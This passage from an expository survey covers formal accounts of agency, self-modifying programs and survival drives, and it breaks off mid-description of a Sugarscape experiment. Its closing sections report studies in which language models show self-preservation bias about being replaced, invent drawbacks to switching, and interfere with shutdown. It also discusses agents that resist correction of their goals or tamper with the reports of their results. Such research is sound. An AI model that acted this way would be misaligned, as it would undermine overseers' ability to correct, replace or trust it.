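The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in the 1980s for reasoning with networks of variables. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others later used it for the boundary of a living thing, as part of the free energy principle. In their version, the blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside.

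Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) that the term "Markov blanket" is used for two different ideas. Pearl's blanket is part of a model and shows which variables the modeller can safely ignore, while Friston's is supposed to be a boundary in the world. The mathematics of Pearl's blanket doesn't establish such a boundary, so anyone who moves from one to the other has to add assumptions and defend them.

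In the thermostat example, the room is also a blanket, between the weather and everything indoors, so the mathematics allows the system to end at either the strip or the walls. If the modeller adds a passing lorry that shakes both the window and the switch, the strip stops being a blanket, even though the thermostat itself hasn't changed. In a row of falling dominoes, each domino is a blanket between those before it and those after it, but this doesn't make part of the row an agent.

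A defender could correctly reply that if a model has the causes right, the independence it predicts is a fact about the world that people can check. This makes blankets useful for rejecting a proposed boundary, such as one with a hidden wire running across it. But many boundaries pass this check, so it can't identify which one surrounds an agent.

### Choosing a frame

Abel and colleagues accept that somebody has to choose where the agent ends and its environment begins. They mention Markov blankets as one way to draw the boundary, and they use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick can be part of what the person senses and acts with, or another object in the surroundings. Similarly, a game-playing program may contain a random-number generator and several layers that process the picture, and a researcher can assign these to the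 agent or to its environment. Abel and colleagues cite a result by Nan Jiang that quantities as basic as the best policy depend on where the boundary is drawn.

Besides drawing the boundary, someone has to choose what counts as acting. A wall that collapses when a wrecking ball hits it might be said to act, but the energy comes from the ball, whereas a bird flaps its own wings. Kenton and colleagues' causal test can help with such cases only after someone has picked the variables. Inferring a goal from behaviour also requires a choice. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, since nothing the system could do would earn more, so some principle is needed to exclude such empty answers. Orseau and colleagues' method produces a probability that they describe as subjective.

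Comparing verdicts from different frames would require a rule for converting one into the other. Physicists have such a rule for motion, so they can describe a train passenger exactly, either as still relative to the seat or as moving relative to the platform. Abel and colleagues don't yet have one for agency. One principle they consider for choosing a frame comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it makes sense to treat something as an agent when this helps to predict it. For example, it is easier to predict a chess program's next move by asking what would win than by tracing currents through its chips.

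The most useful boundary can depend on the purpose. Someone predicting how a blind person will cross a street should include the cane, but a doctor treating the same person's broken wrist can leave it out. The choice of boundary also affects the argument about whether feedback needs a body. Ma and Narayanan's money-earning agent has no body if we count only its software, but it has a pair of hands if we also count the human who carries out its instructions.

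## Whether a system can specify and check its own rewriting

A program that rewrites itself needs a description of itself to work on. Mathematicians showed long ago that a program can have a complete one, even though it can seem that the description would have to include a copy of itself, which would include another copy, and so on. Checking whether a rewrite is good remains difficult.

### Programs that contain their own description

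In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann designed, on paper, a machine that builds copies of itself. One part, the constructor, builds whatever a stored description specifies. A second part, the copier, duplicates the description without interpreting it. If the description specifies both parts, the constructor builds a new machine, the copier supplies it with the description, and the new machine can do the same. The description doesn't have to contain itself, because the machine uses it both as instructions and as something to copy.

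The same trick works in English:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the instruction itself.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, makes the idea general. Let g(p, x) be any computable rule that takes the text of a program p and an input x. Then there is a program e for which

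e(x) = g(e, x)

Kleene's recursion theorem says that for any computable function g(p, x), there is a program e that outputs g(e, x) when run on x. If g counts the letters in p, then e prints its own length. If g changes the third line of p and runs the result on x, then e rewrites itself and runs the new version. So a system can specify its own rewriting exactly, but the theorem applies equally to changes that ruin the program.

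### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the rewards and penalties, including the penalty for using computation.

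The proof searcher generates possible replacements for the program, together with proofs about them. It looks for a proof that

u(switch to the replacement at time t) > u(carry on as before)

where u is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The time t lies slightly in the future, because checking the proof takes time too. Once the searcher has such a proof, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite the problem solver, the proof searcher or both. It can't overwrite a few parts that belong to the hardware, such as the clock.

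In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly, but the initial program wastes time on a long set-up phase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine runs for 100,000 steps, pressing the lever earns one point per step, and the set-up takes 90,000 steps. At step 1,000 the searcher finds a replacement that takes 100 steps to install and then presses the lever until the end, earning 98,900 points. The original program would earn at most 10,000, so the switch looks obviously right.

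But "carry on as before" includes continuing to search. If the searcher would have found a replacement at step 1,050 that installs in 20 steps, waiting would earn 98,930 points. The inequality for the first replacement is then false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it. This is why Schmidhuber can show that any switch the machine makes is the best available, not just an improvement, given its axioms and search method. The drawback is that each proof has to cover everything the search might find later.

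Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove some true statements. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore real improvements that it can't prove useful. Schmidhuber answers that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. This is unconvincing, because engineers often adopt a change that nobody has proved useful after trying it and finding that it works.

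### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A harder problem appears when the replacement will itself act on proofs. Suppose program A does something only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that doing it is safe. A considers installing B, which follows the same rule with the same axioms. A can't list everything B will do, since B may meet situations that A has not foreseen. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever B proves is true. For every statement S, T would have to prove

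if T proves S, then S is true.

Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble in the five-and-ten problem, shows that T can prove this only for statements S that it can already prove outright. The theorem follows fairly quickly from another of Gödel's results, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Add to T the assumption that S is false. The enlarged system then proves that T does not prove S.
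3. "T does not prove S" is another way of saying that adding "S is false" to T causes no contradiction. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent.
5. If assuming that S is false leads to a contradiction, then T proves S.

Now let S be "2 + 2 = 5". If T could prove that its own proofs of this statement are trustworthy, it would prove that 2 + 2 = 5. A consistent T therefore can't give the general guarantee, and A can't approve B on that basis, even though B reasons exactly as A does. The LessWrong entry *tiling agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. ("Tiling" refers to agents that make similar agents, which make more in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.)

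The obstacle is that the old version of the system must trust the new version's proofs before they have been found. Once the new version has found a particular proof, the old version can check it line by line. Schmidhuber argues that a proof in favour of one rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites that follow from it. That is correct when such a proof exists, but Löb's theorem gives a reason to doubt that one often will if the new version is to rely on proofs as strong as the old version's.

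One remedy is to let each program approve only successors with weaker axioms. Let T₁ be a set of axioms T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A program that uses T₁ can then approve a successor that uses T₀. But a program that starts with T₁₀ can approve only ten generations of successors, and each must be a weaker reasoner than the last, which conflicts with the goal of self-improvement.

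A designer could instead allow any successor that keeps the same axioms and the same rule, without requiring a proof that the axioms are sound. But then no version could improve its axioms. Giving successors more trust can cause a different problem, which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in 2014 with the procrastination paradox. In the paradox, a program must ensure that someone eventually presses a button, no matter when. If each version fully trusts the next to ensure this, each one leaves the task to its successor and nobody ever presses the button.

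Another remedy is to use probability instead of proof. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, improves them as it computes, and comes to treat its own later probabilities as reliable. It is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, without specifying when it becomes reliable. Even a small risk of error also accumulates over many rewrites. If each of 100 rewrites independently has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

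The profile *Abram Demski*, from the research training programme MATS, includes a current question about when one reasoner of this kind should trust another. *Seeking Collaborators* calls self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modifications. An informal note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, has a mildly encouraging result for one model of such an agent. An error in predicting the agent's later choices weakens the guarantee only by the size of the error. The errors still have to shrink as the agent learns, and the result doesn't ensure that they will.

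### What Rice's theorem rules out

If a program can't verify its successor, a separate checker might be able to, but not in every case. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it would ever delete a user's files. Someone who wanted to know whether a program p ever stops could write a new program that runs p in a sealed-off copy of the computer and deletes the user's files if p stops. The checker could then determine whether p stops by determining whether the new program ever deletes the files. It would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

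The theorem is about what programs do, so a checker can still tell whether a program's text has fewer than 100 lines. It also applies only to checkers that must answer correctly for every program. A checker that may answer "don't know" can be right whenever it does answer, for example when it reports that a program that only prints "hello" deletes nothing. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that one can check any single, fixed, finite system by going through everything it could do, though this may take impossibly long. A system with 30 bits of memory has about a billion possible states, but one with 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

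Schmidhuber similarly defends his machine by arguing that Rice's theorem depends on infinite ranges of inputs, while a machine with a limited life will encounter only a limited number of events. A self-rewriting system could also accept only changes that its checker can verify, though it would then reject some good ones.

Gumbau Mezquita extends Rice's theorem from programs to rewrites. Let Φ be a rule that turns each program into its next version, and let P be a property such as safety. If Φ sometimes destroys P, then under fairly mild conditions no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the rewrite leaves P unchanged. The theorem is sound, but Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that nobody can certify that a system will stay safe unless the system eventually stops changing what it computes.

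A general checker for rewrites is impossible, but a designer may still be able to choose a starting program and a kind of rewriting for which a proof exists. For example, let the property P be "prints an even number on every input", and let the rewriting rule Φ add 2 to the number a program prints, except that 0 becomes 1. This rule meets the conditions of the theorem, since it turns a program that always prints 0 into one that always prints 1. But if the starting program always prints 2, its successive versions print 4, 6, 8 and so on. The program never stops changing, and a one-line proof shows that every version prints an even number.

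### Whether an agent would keep its goals

Proving that a rewrite is useful requires a standard of usefulness, and an agent that can change anything about itself could change that standard too. Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable agents would protect their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the agent still pursue it.

Orseau and Ring examined the question in 2011 with an offer they called the Simpleton Gambit. The agent can have the best possible rewards forever if it lets itself become a program too simple to act intelligently. An agent that cares only about reward has every reason to accept, but one that seeks knowledge has reason to refuse because it would learn very little as a simpleton.

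*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves theorems about this question. In its model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the policy or goal it will have at the next step. The agent selects its next policy by name, for example by giving the text of a program. The names are necessary because a policy's choices can't include every possible policy. Each way of choosing is itself a policy, and there are always more ways of choosing than there are choices.

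Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves, and gets a reward for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its goal with one that gives full marks whatever happens. Suppose, to add some numbers, that the agent has ten games left. With its present goal it would win six of them. With the new goal it would have no reason to play well, and would win one. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would value the two options like this:

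| Agent | How it judges the future | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that it will go on playing as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how the change would affect its play | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it might accidentally ruin its own play. The realistic agent keeps its goal, and Everitt and colleagues prove that every later version will choose as well as the original would have, judged by the original goal. The agent needs no penalty for rewriting itself and remains free to make harmless changes, such as running faster. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had argued that an agent would not choose to change its goal, but assumed that the agent rewrites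 itself only for a definite gain. The later theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

The theorem covers only situations that the agent reaches. It also assumes that the agent knows what every rewrite would do and can work out the expected result of all its future choices. An agent with those abilities can predict its successor directly, so it doesn't face the Löbian obstacle, but no real program has those abilities. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

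Keeping a goal can also be a fault. If the designers specified the wrong goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected score.

Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-rewriting in this model, because one fixed policy can represent it. The model also leaves out the physical machinery that replaces a policy, and it assumes that the change doesn't affect what the agent observes.

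### Whether something has to stay fixed

A realistic agent's successors can differ from it in almost any way, as long as they serve the original goal equally well. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that every self-modification depends on some structure that it leaves unchanged. Otherwise nobody could say that the result was a modified version of the same system rather than a different system. Perrier calls this structure a "supplement", a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. Von Neumann's machine has one, because it doesn't rewrite its description while building from it.

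Perrier describes a system's state as a list of numbers, one for each part, and represents what happens to it by operators, which are rules that turn one such list into another. U is the update that changes the system. D tells the parts apart by multiplying each one by a different label. R is the system's representation of itself, and it is built up from D. The main tool is the commutator:

[U, D] = UD − DU

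This is zero if U and D give the same result in either order. Take a system with two parts, x and y, labelled 1 and 2, where D multiplies each part by its label. An update that triples x leads to (3x, 2y) in either order, so the state changes but the distinction between the parts remains. An update that swaps the parts leads to (y, 2x) if the swap comes first and (2y, x) if D comes first.

Perrier's first theorem shows algebraically that if U and D don't commute, U and R usually don't either, except where terms cancel. When U and R don't commute, the system's description of itself after the update differs from an updated copy of its old description.

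The algebra represents what stays fixed as a projector Π, an operator that keeps some of the state and sets the rest to zero. Perrier counts Π as an unconditional mark of the system's identity if it commutes with U, D and R. A corollary shows that a Π that commutes with U and D must also commute with [U, D]. This limits the choice of Π but doesn't rule out every option. For example, if an update to a three-part system swaps the first two parts and leaves the third alone, the third part could serve as the mark.

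Perrier excludes that case by defining a "strongly self-modifying" system as one whose update does not commute with the projector for any single part. But an update can meet this definition and still preserve a group of parts. Suppose it swaps the first of four parts with the second, and the third with the fourth. No single part stays where it was, but the first two remain the same pair. The projector that keeps this pair commutes with U and D, and also with R in the simplest case, where R is just D. Perrier writes only that no unconditional mark is available "in general", which is compatible with this example. The algebra does not sufficiently support the larger conclusion that strong self-modification may undermine a superintelligent system's identity.

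The claim that something must stay fixed is the argument's premise and is not derived from the algebra. It is plausible for any single change, but the structure that stays fixed could differ each time. A cell gradually replaces its material, and people still count it as the same cell. Programmers track software through hundreds of versions by keeping records outside it, as Perrier also mentions. A formal description of self-rewriting therefore does not need a permanent core if it states what counts as the same system from one step to the next.

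### Systems that test their changes

The people who build self-rewriting systems have mostly given up on proof. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no one had a workable version of the Gödel machine until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the Darwin Gödel Machine then replaced the requirement for a proof with testing. Each new agent that still works joins an archive, from which the system chooses the parents of later agents. The archive keeps agents that are not the current best, because one of them may have better descendants. For example, an agent might gain a file-search tool and score slightly worse, but one of its descendants might learn to use the tool well.

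The agents can't change how the archive is maintained or how parents are chosen. The *Darwin Godel Machine* paper leaves letting them do so to future work. Perrier describes the system as altering the framework that evaluates its agents, which doesn't match the paper's account. The system does, however, have the kind of fixed structure that Perrier's argument requires.

The system uses coding scores to choose parents, but Wang, Piękos and colleagues report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that these scores don't match an agent's potential for improving itself. They estimate that potential from the performance of the agent's clade, an idea borrowed from the biologist Julian Huxley that means an ancestor together with all its descendants. Suppose agent A scores 50% and its descendants average 45%, while agent B scores 40% and its descendants average 55%. A clade measure favours B, even though A's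 own score is higher.

This comes closer to measuring self-rewriting than a coding score alone does. It is still indirect, because the descendants' scores are themselves coding scores. It also requires many descendants to produce a reliable figure.

Other systems let agents change more. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Gödel Agent, which alters its own code while running and aims to search all possible agent designs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* adds that Gödel Agent and a 2026 system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and reports gains in more than one field. Someone still has to choose the tasks used to measure these gains.

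Testing, unlike proof, is also subject to chance. An agent with a true success rate of 50% will usually score between 40 and 60 on a test of 100 tasks. If 100 new agents were all this good, the best of them would probably score about 62, and a system that kept the highest scorer would record an improvement where there was none. Testing again on new tasks would expose the mistake, but it would take more computation and still couldn't cover situations that nobody thought to include. Gumbau Mezquita argues that for any limited scheme of checks that never rejects good evidence, one can construct a series of versions that passes every check while breaking the safety rule throughout. The argument does not establish how likely such a series is in practice.

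The gap between what systems can do and what theory can guarantee is even wider for robots. In *Self-evolving Embodied AI*, Feng, Wang and Zhu (2026) distinguish adaptive systems, which adjust their behaviour within a given design, from self-evolving ones, which change the design. They want robots that revise their memory, tasks, model of the world, model of their own body, learning methods and the body itself. No existing system does all of this. Robots can already rearrange modules or swap sensors, but a fundamentally new body may need a long cycle of design, manufacture and testing, so hardware can't change as fast as software.

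Feng and colleagues consider a system's redesign of its own model the least mature of the software parts, and they find too little theory to guarantee that the process will settle, remain stable or stay safe. The code of the Darwin Gödel Machine formally describes a procedure, since two people could read it and run the same process. But neither could use it to work out what the hundredth agent would be like without producing the ninety-nine before it.

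## Whether a drive to survive can be written as a goal

In the standard agent and environment framework, a goal is a number that the agent tries to maximise. Writing down a drive to survive means finding a number that rises when a system becomes more likely to survive and falls when it is in danger. Researchers have proposed several such numbers, and some of them predict animal behaviour well. Critics object that a system could maximise any of them without its own survival mattering to it. Others think nobody needs to write the drive down, because an agent with almost any goal already has a reason to keep existing.

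### Ashby's essential variables

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave one of the earliest formal accounts in *Design for a Brain* (1952). An animal can live only while a few quantities, such as its temperature and blood sugar, stay within certain limits. Ashby called these its essential variables. If y is one of them, and a and b are its limits, the animal survives as long as

a ≤ y ≤ b

holds for every essential variable. Nothing here has to be as large as possible. Any behaviour that keeps all the variables within their limits is as good as any other.

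In 1948 Ashby had finished building a machine on this principle, the homeostat. It had four connected units, each with a magnet that could swing to either side, and the position of each magnet affected the movement of all four. Roughly, if x₁ to x₄ are the positions,

dx₁/dt = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂ + a₁₃x₃ + a₁₄x₄

and the other three magnets follow equations of the same form. The numbers a₁₁, a₁₂ and so on are the strengths of the connections. With some values the magnets settle in the middle, and with others they swing out to the ends.

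When a magnet went past its limits, a switch gave its unit a new set of connection strengths, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, so the machine had 25⁴ = 390,625 possible wirings. It kept switching until it reached a wiring that held all four magnets near the middle. If Ashby then reversed a connection by hand, the magnets swung out and the switching began again.

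The homeostat is a formal description of both self-rewriting and survival, since the machine changes its own wiring exactly when an essential variable leaves its limits. But Ashby recognised that random search becomes impractical in larger systems. Suppose a system has 20 essential variables, and each new wiring gives each variable an even chance of returning within its limits. The search takes about a million attempts on average if all 20 have to return at once, but only about two per variable if the system can keep the parts that already work.

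An animal would not survive even a short search of this kind if every failure raised its temperature to 50 degrees. The homeostat could keep searching because a magnet at the end of its range did not damage the machine. Ashby chose the limits, much as Egbert chose what counted as death for a simulated bacterium.

### Reward as the reduction of a need

Ashby's limits show when something is wrong, but an animal that learns also needs to know which actions help. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn the distance from a healthy state into a reward. Each internal quantity h has an ideal value h*, its set point. The animal's drive is

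D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

If m and n are both 2, D is the straight-line distance between the animal's state and the ideal one. An animal that is 3 units short of sugar and 4 units too cold then has a drive of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The table shows what it gains from food and warmth.

| Event | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
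|---|---|---|---|
| Eats 3 units of sugar while still cold | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Warms up fully while still hungry | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Eats 3 units when already warm | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Eats 6 units when already warm | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The same meal is worth 1 to a cold animal and 3 to a warm one, and a meal twice as large is worth nothing because it overshoots. In Legg and Hutter's scheme the environment supplies the reward, whereas here the reward depends on the state of the animal's body. Other values of m and n fit more of animals' behavior. With n = 4 and m = 2, one unit of sugar is worth 9 − 4 = 5 to an animal 3 units short and 36 − 25 = 11 to one 6 units short, so food becomes more rewarding as hunger grows.

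The theory also gives a reason for preferring early rewards to late ones. Two animals might both start with a drive of 5. One goes to its set point and comes back, so its drive goes from 5 to 0 to 5. The other's drive rises to 12 before returning to 5. If later rewards count in full, the total is 5 − 5 = 0 for the first animal and −7 + 7 = 0 for the second, so the dangerous path looks as good as the healthy one. If each later reward counts for 0.9 of the one before, the totals are 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 and −7 + 6.3 = −0.7. Keramati and Gutkin prove in general that when an animal discounts the future, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the discounted total of its deviations smallest.

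Their model accounts for behaviour that a simple thermostat could not produce. In an earlier experiment, researchers injected animals daily with alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. The drop in temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated animal that learned from drive reduction came to do the same. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to animals' appetite for salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to feeding over long periods.

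This formula describes needs precisely, but it doesn't describe survival because it has no point at which the animal dies. A drive of 12 is worse than a drive of 5, but if 12 is fatal, the modeller has to add that separately, and also has to supply the set points.

### The free energy principle

Keramati and Gutkin mention that one can read the drive as surprise, in the technical sense of −ln p, where p is the probability of finding the animal in its present state. If a fish spends 99.9% of its time in water, its surprise there is 0.001, and on dry land it is −ln 0.001 = 6.9. Friston's free energy principle builds a whole theory of living things on this quantity. Its central equation is

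F = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

Here o is what the organism senses, s is the hidden causes of its sensations, and q(s) is its current guess about them. KL measures how far the guess is from the best possible one and is never negative, so the free energy F is never smaller than the surprise. An organism can reduce F by improving its guess, which is perception, or by changing what it senses, which is action. A fish stranded on a beach can reduce F by getting back into the water.

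In this equation, p encodes the drive to survive. The fish avoids the beach because the model treats water as its normal place, and it would go ashore if the model gave beaches a high probability. Critics have asked why an organism that minimises surprise doesn't stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. Defenders answer that an animal expects to be fed and would find starvation surprising. This answer is consistent, but the expectations then play the same role as Keramati and Gutkin's set points, and evolution or the modeller still has to supply them. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, which extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory, likewise finds that one can view both learning and the choice of actions as reducing surprise.

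Friston's larger claim is that any system with a Markov blanket that keeps its form over time will look as if it were minimising F. In 2021 Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai showed that different papers used definitions of a Markov blanket that were not equivalent, and that important steps in the derivation required unstated assumptions. They also described systems that met the conditions of the original theorem but whose internal states did not behave like guesses about the outside. Friston and his colleagues replied that the criticism concerned an early formulation. Biehl and his co-authors did not claim to have refuted the general idea, but their results mean that one cannot assume a system acts on a model of its world just because it persists.

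The philosopher Kathryn Nave objects to the principle in *A Drive to Survive* (2025). The principle describes systems that keep returning to a typical range of states, and a stone does this better than an animal. An organism is precarious and stays alive by continually replacing its parts and changing how they are organised, so Nave doubts that a fixed list of variables, which p requires, can describe what it preserves. A modeller could answer that body temperature remains a sensible variable while every molecule in the body changes. This works for the variables doctors measure, but it is less convincing for a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly, because much of what the model would have treated as normal stops being normal.

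### Keeping options open

Another approach avoids set points. The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross proposed that intelligence is a process that acts to keep as many futures open as possible. Edge's *Intelligence As a Property* reports that a simple physical process of this kind, called causal entropic forcing, reproduced model versions of upright walking, tool use and social cooperation, though nobody had programmed any of these as a goal.

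Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is a related measure that is easier to calculate. It is the amount of information an agent's actions can carry into what it senses later. In a predictable world, this is log₂ of the number of different results the agent can bring about. A robot that can stay put or move to any of four neighbouring squares has an empowerment of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. In a corner, it can reach only three squares, including its own, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. With a flat battery, it can only stay put, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

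Scoring a state by how many different outcomes an agent can bring about from it makes death the worst state without anyone having to specify that, which is an advantage over the other formulas. But someone still has to choose how far ahead to look and which differences between outcomes count. If every arrangement counted, a robot that could rattle a box of beads in a thousand ways would score well. An agent that pursued only this measure would also have no reason to use its options.

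Starzyk, in *Motivation in Embodied Intelligence*, starts from discomfort instead, and defines embodied intelligence as a mechanism that learns how to survive in a hostile environment. The hostility has to be persistent. For example, a robot's battery runs down however well the robot has done, and a sensor registers the falling charge as increasing pain. The machine learns which actions reduce its pains and builds more abstract goals on top of these simple ones. Something that survives without learning, such as a virus, doesn't count as intelligent, which at least partly answers Legg and Hutter's worry about bacteria. Starzyk criticises Pfeifer for leaving a robot's values in the designer's mind rather than in the robot. The same criticism applies to Starzyk's primitive pains, since the designer decides which sensors signal pain.

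### How a constant can reverse the drive

Small choices in such formulas can have large effects. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study what AIXI and related agents would do about their own deaths in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They define death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations and so takes no more actions. If the probabilities an agent assigns to its possible next observations add up to 0.8, the missing 0.2 is its estimate of the chance that it will die first.

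A dead agent receives no further reward, so death is mathematically equivalent to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Nobody has to program this 0 into the agent. Whether 0 is a good or bad result depends on the other rewards.

Suppose an agent has ten steps left and knows how its world works. The numbers here are invented. A safe job pays 0.6 a step. A risky job has a 50% chance of killing the agent immediately, and pays 0.9 a step if the agent survives. The agent can also choose certain death. The table shows the expected totals when the designer subtracts a constant from every reward.

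| Rewards | Safe job | Risky job | Certain death | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 6 | 4.5 | 0 | Safe job |
| 0.5 less at each step | 1 | 2 | 0 | Risky job |
| 1 less at each step | −4 | −0.5 | 0 | Death |
| 1 less, including each step after death | −4 | −5.5 | −10 | Safe job |

In the third row, for example, the safe job gives a total reward of 10 × (0.6 − 1) = −4, and the risky job gives half of 10 × (0.9 − 1), or −0.5. Adding or subtracting a constant normally doesn't affect a choice, because it changes every option's total by the same amount. Here the constant applies only to the steps that the agent lives through, so it changes the total for a long life more than for a short one. In the last row, death is an explicit state whose reward changes by the same constant, so the choice is again unaffected.

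Martin and colleagues prove that if all rewards are between 0 and 1, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever it can get any reward by living. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent chooses certain death whenever it can. The standard version of the agent therefore has a drive to survive only because of the range chosen for its rewards. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this to make an agent end itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous, but admit that such an agent would bring its own risks.

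AIXI, which has to learn about its world, is also a poor judge of danger. Suppose it gives equal weight to two worlds that are identical except that one carries a 10% chance of death at every step and the other is safe. The probability of surviving 20 steps is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, in the dangerous world and 100% in the safe one. If AIXI survives them, its belief in the dangerous world falls from 50% to about 11%, though the real risk has not changed. Only its own death would correct this belief, and it can't learn from that. An agent that has stayed away from a cliff, however, can go on believing that the fall would kill it, because an agent that never jumps has the same experience whether or not the fall is deadly.

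A formula of this kind can therefore represent a drive to survive, and two people who used it would get the same answers. But it doesn't determine how bad death is, so somebody has to decide that by comparing death with everything else that might happen to the agent.

### Survival as a means to other goals

Omohundro argues that an agent has to stay in existence to finish its task. If so, nobody has to decide separately how bad destruction is for many agents, because the task determines it. Suppose a delivery robot has ten parcels left and a 20% chance of being destroyed at once if it carries on. A repair would remove the risk but mean one fewer delivery. Carrying on gives 0.8 × 10 = 8 deliveries on average and the repair gives 9, so the robot gets the repair. With three parcels left, carrying on gives 2.4 and the repair gives 2, so it takes the risk.

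Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical version in 2021. If being switched off leads to one outcome and staying on can lead to any of three others, an agent with random preferences among the four will need to stay on to reach its favourite three times out of four. The result depends on how goals are distributed, so it doesn't show that the goals people give to machines will favour staying on.

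On this account, the motivation to survive needs no separate formula because it is part of the agent's ordinary pursuit of reward. A built-in drive to survive could lead to different behavior. If a replacement would deliver twelve parcels instead of ten, a robot whose only goal is to make deliveries should accept being replaced, while one with a separate drive to survive might refuse.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model's decision about replacing an AI system depends on whether it is the system being replaced. Each of 23 models was given 1,000 generated decisions about whether to replace an AI system with a new one that had slightly better test results. The models made each decision twice with identical figures, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one.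 A model's self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which it voted to keep the old system when it was the old one and to install the new system when it was the new one. The rates ran from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and more than half the models exceeded 40%.

Models were most biased when the new system was less than two percentage points better. In the old system's role, they often invented drawbacks to switching that they dismissed in the other role. Longer reasoning reduced the bias, and one model's rate fell from 70% to 38%. Telling a model that its successor was a continuation of itself also reduced the bias.

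These results don't fit Omohundro's account well, because an agent concerned only with the task should give the same answer whatever its role. They don't clearly show a drive to survive either, because models also argued for the new system when given that role, even though the new system is in no danger. Models may simply argue for whichever side they are given.

Experiments on shutdown have a similar problem. In some, language-model agents interfered with attempts to switch them off before they had finished a task. Critics argue that the agents had conflicting instructions and may have put the task first without any tendency to preserve themselves.

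### Language models in worlds where they can die

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested whether agents show a drive to survive without being given survival as a goal. They adapted Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food. In their version, a language model chooses each agent's actions on a 30 by 30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and producing offspring uses 150. A food source gives 50. Agents can see nearby squares, send messages, give energy away, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. They are given no goal, but they are told that they die if their energy falls below zero.

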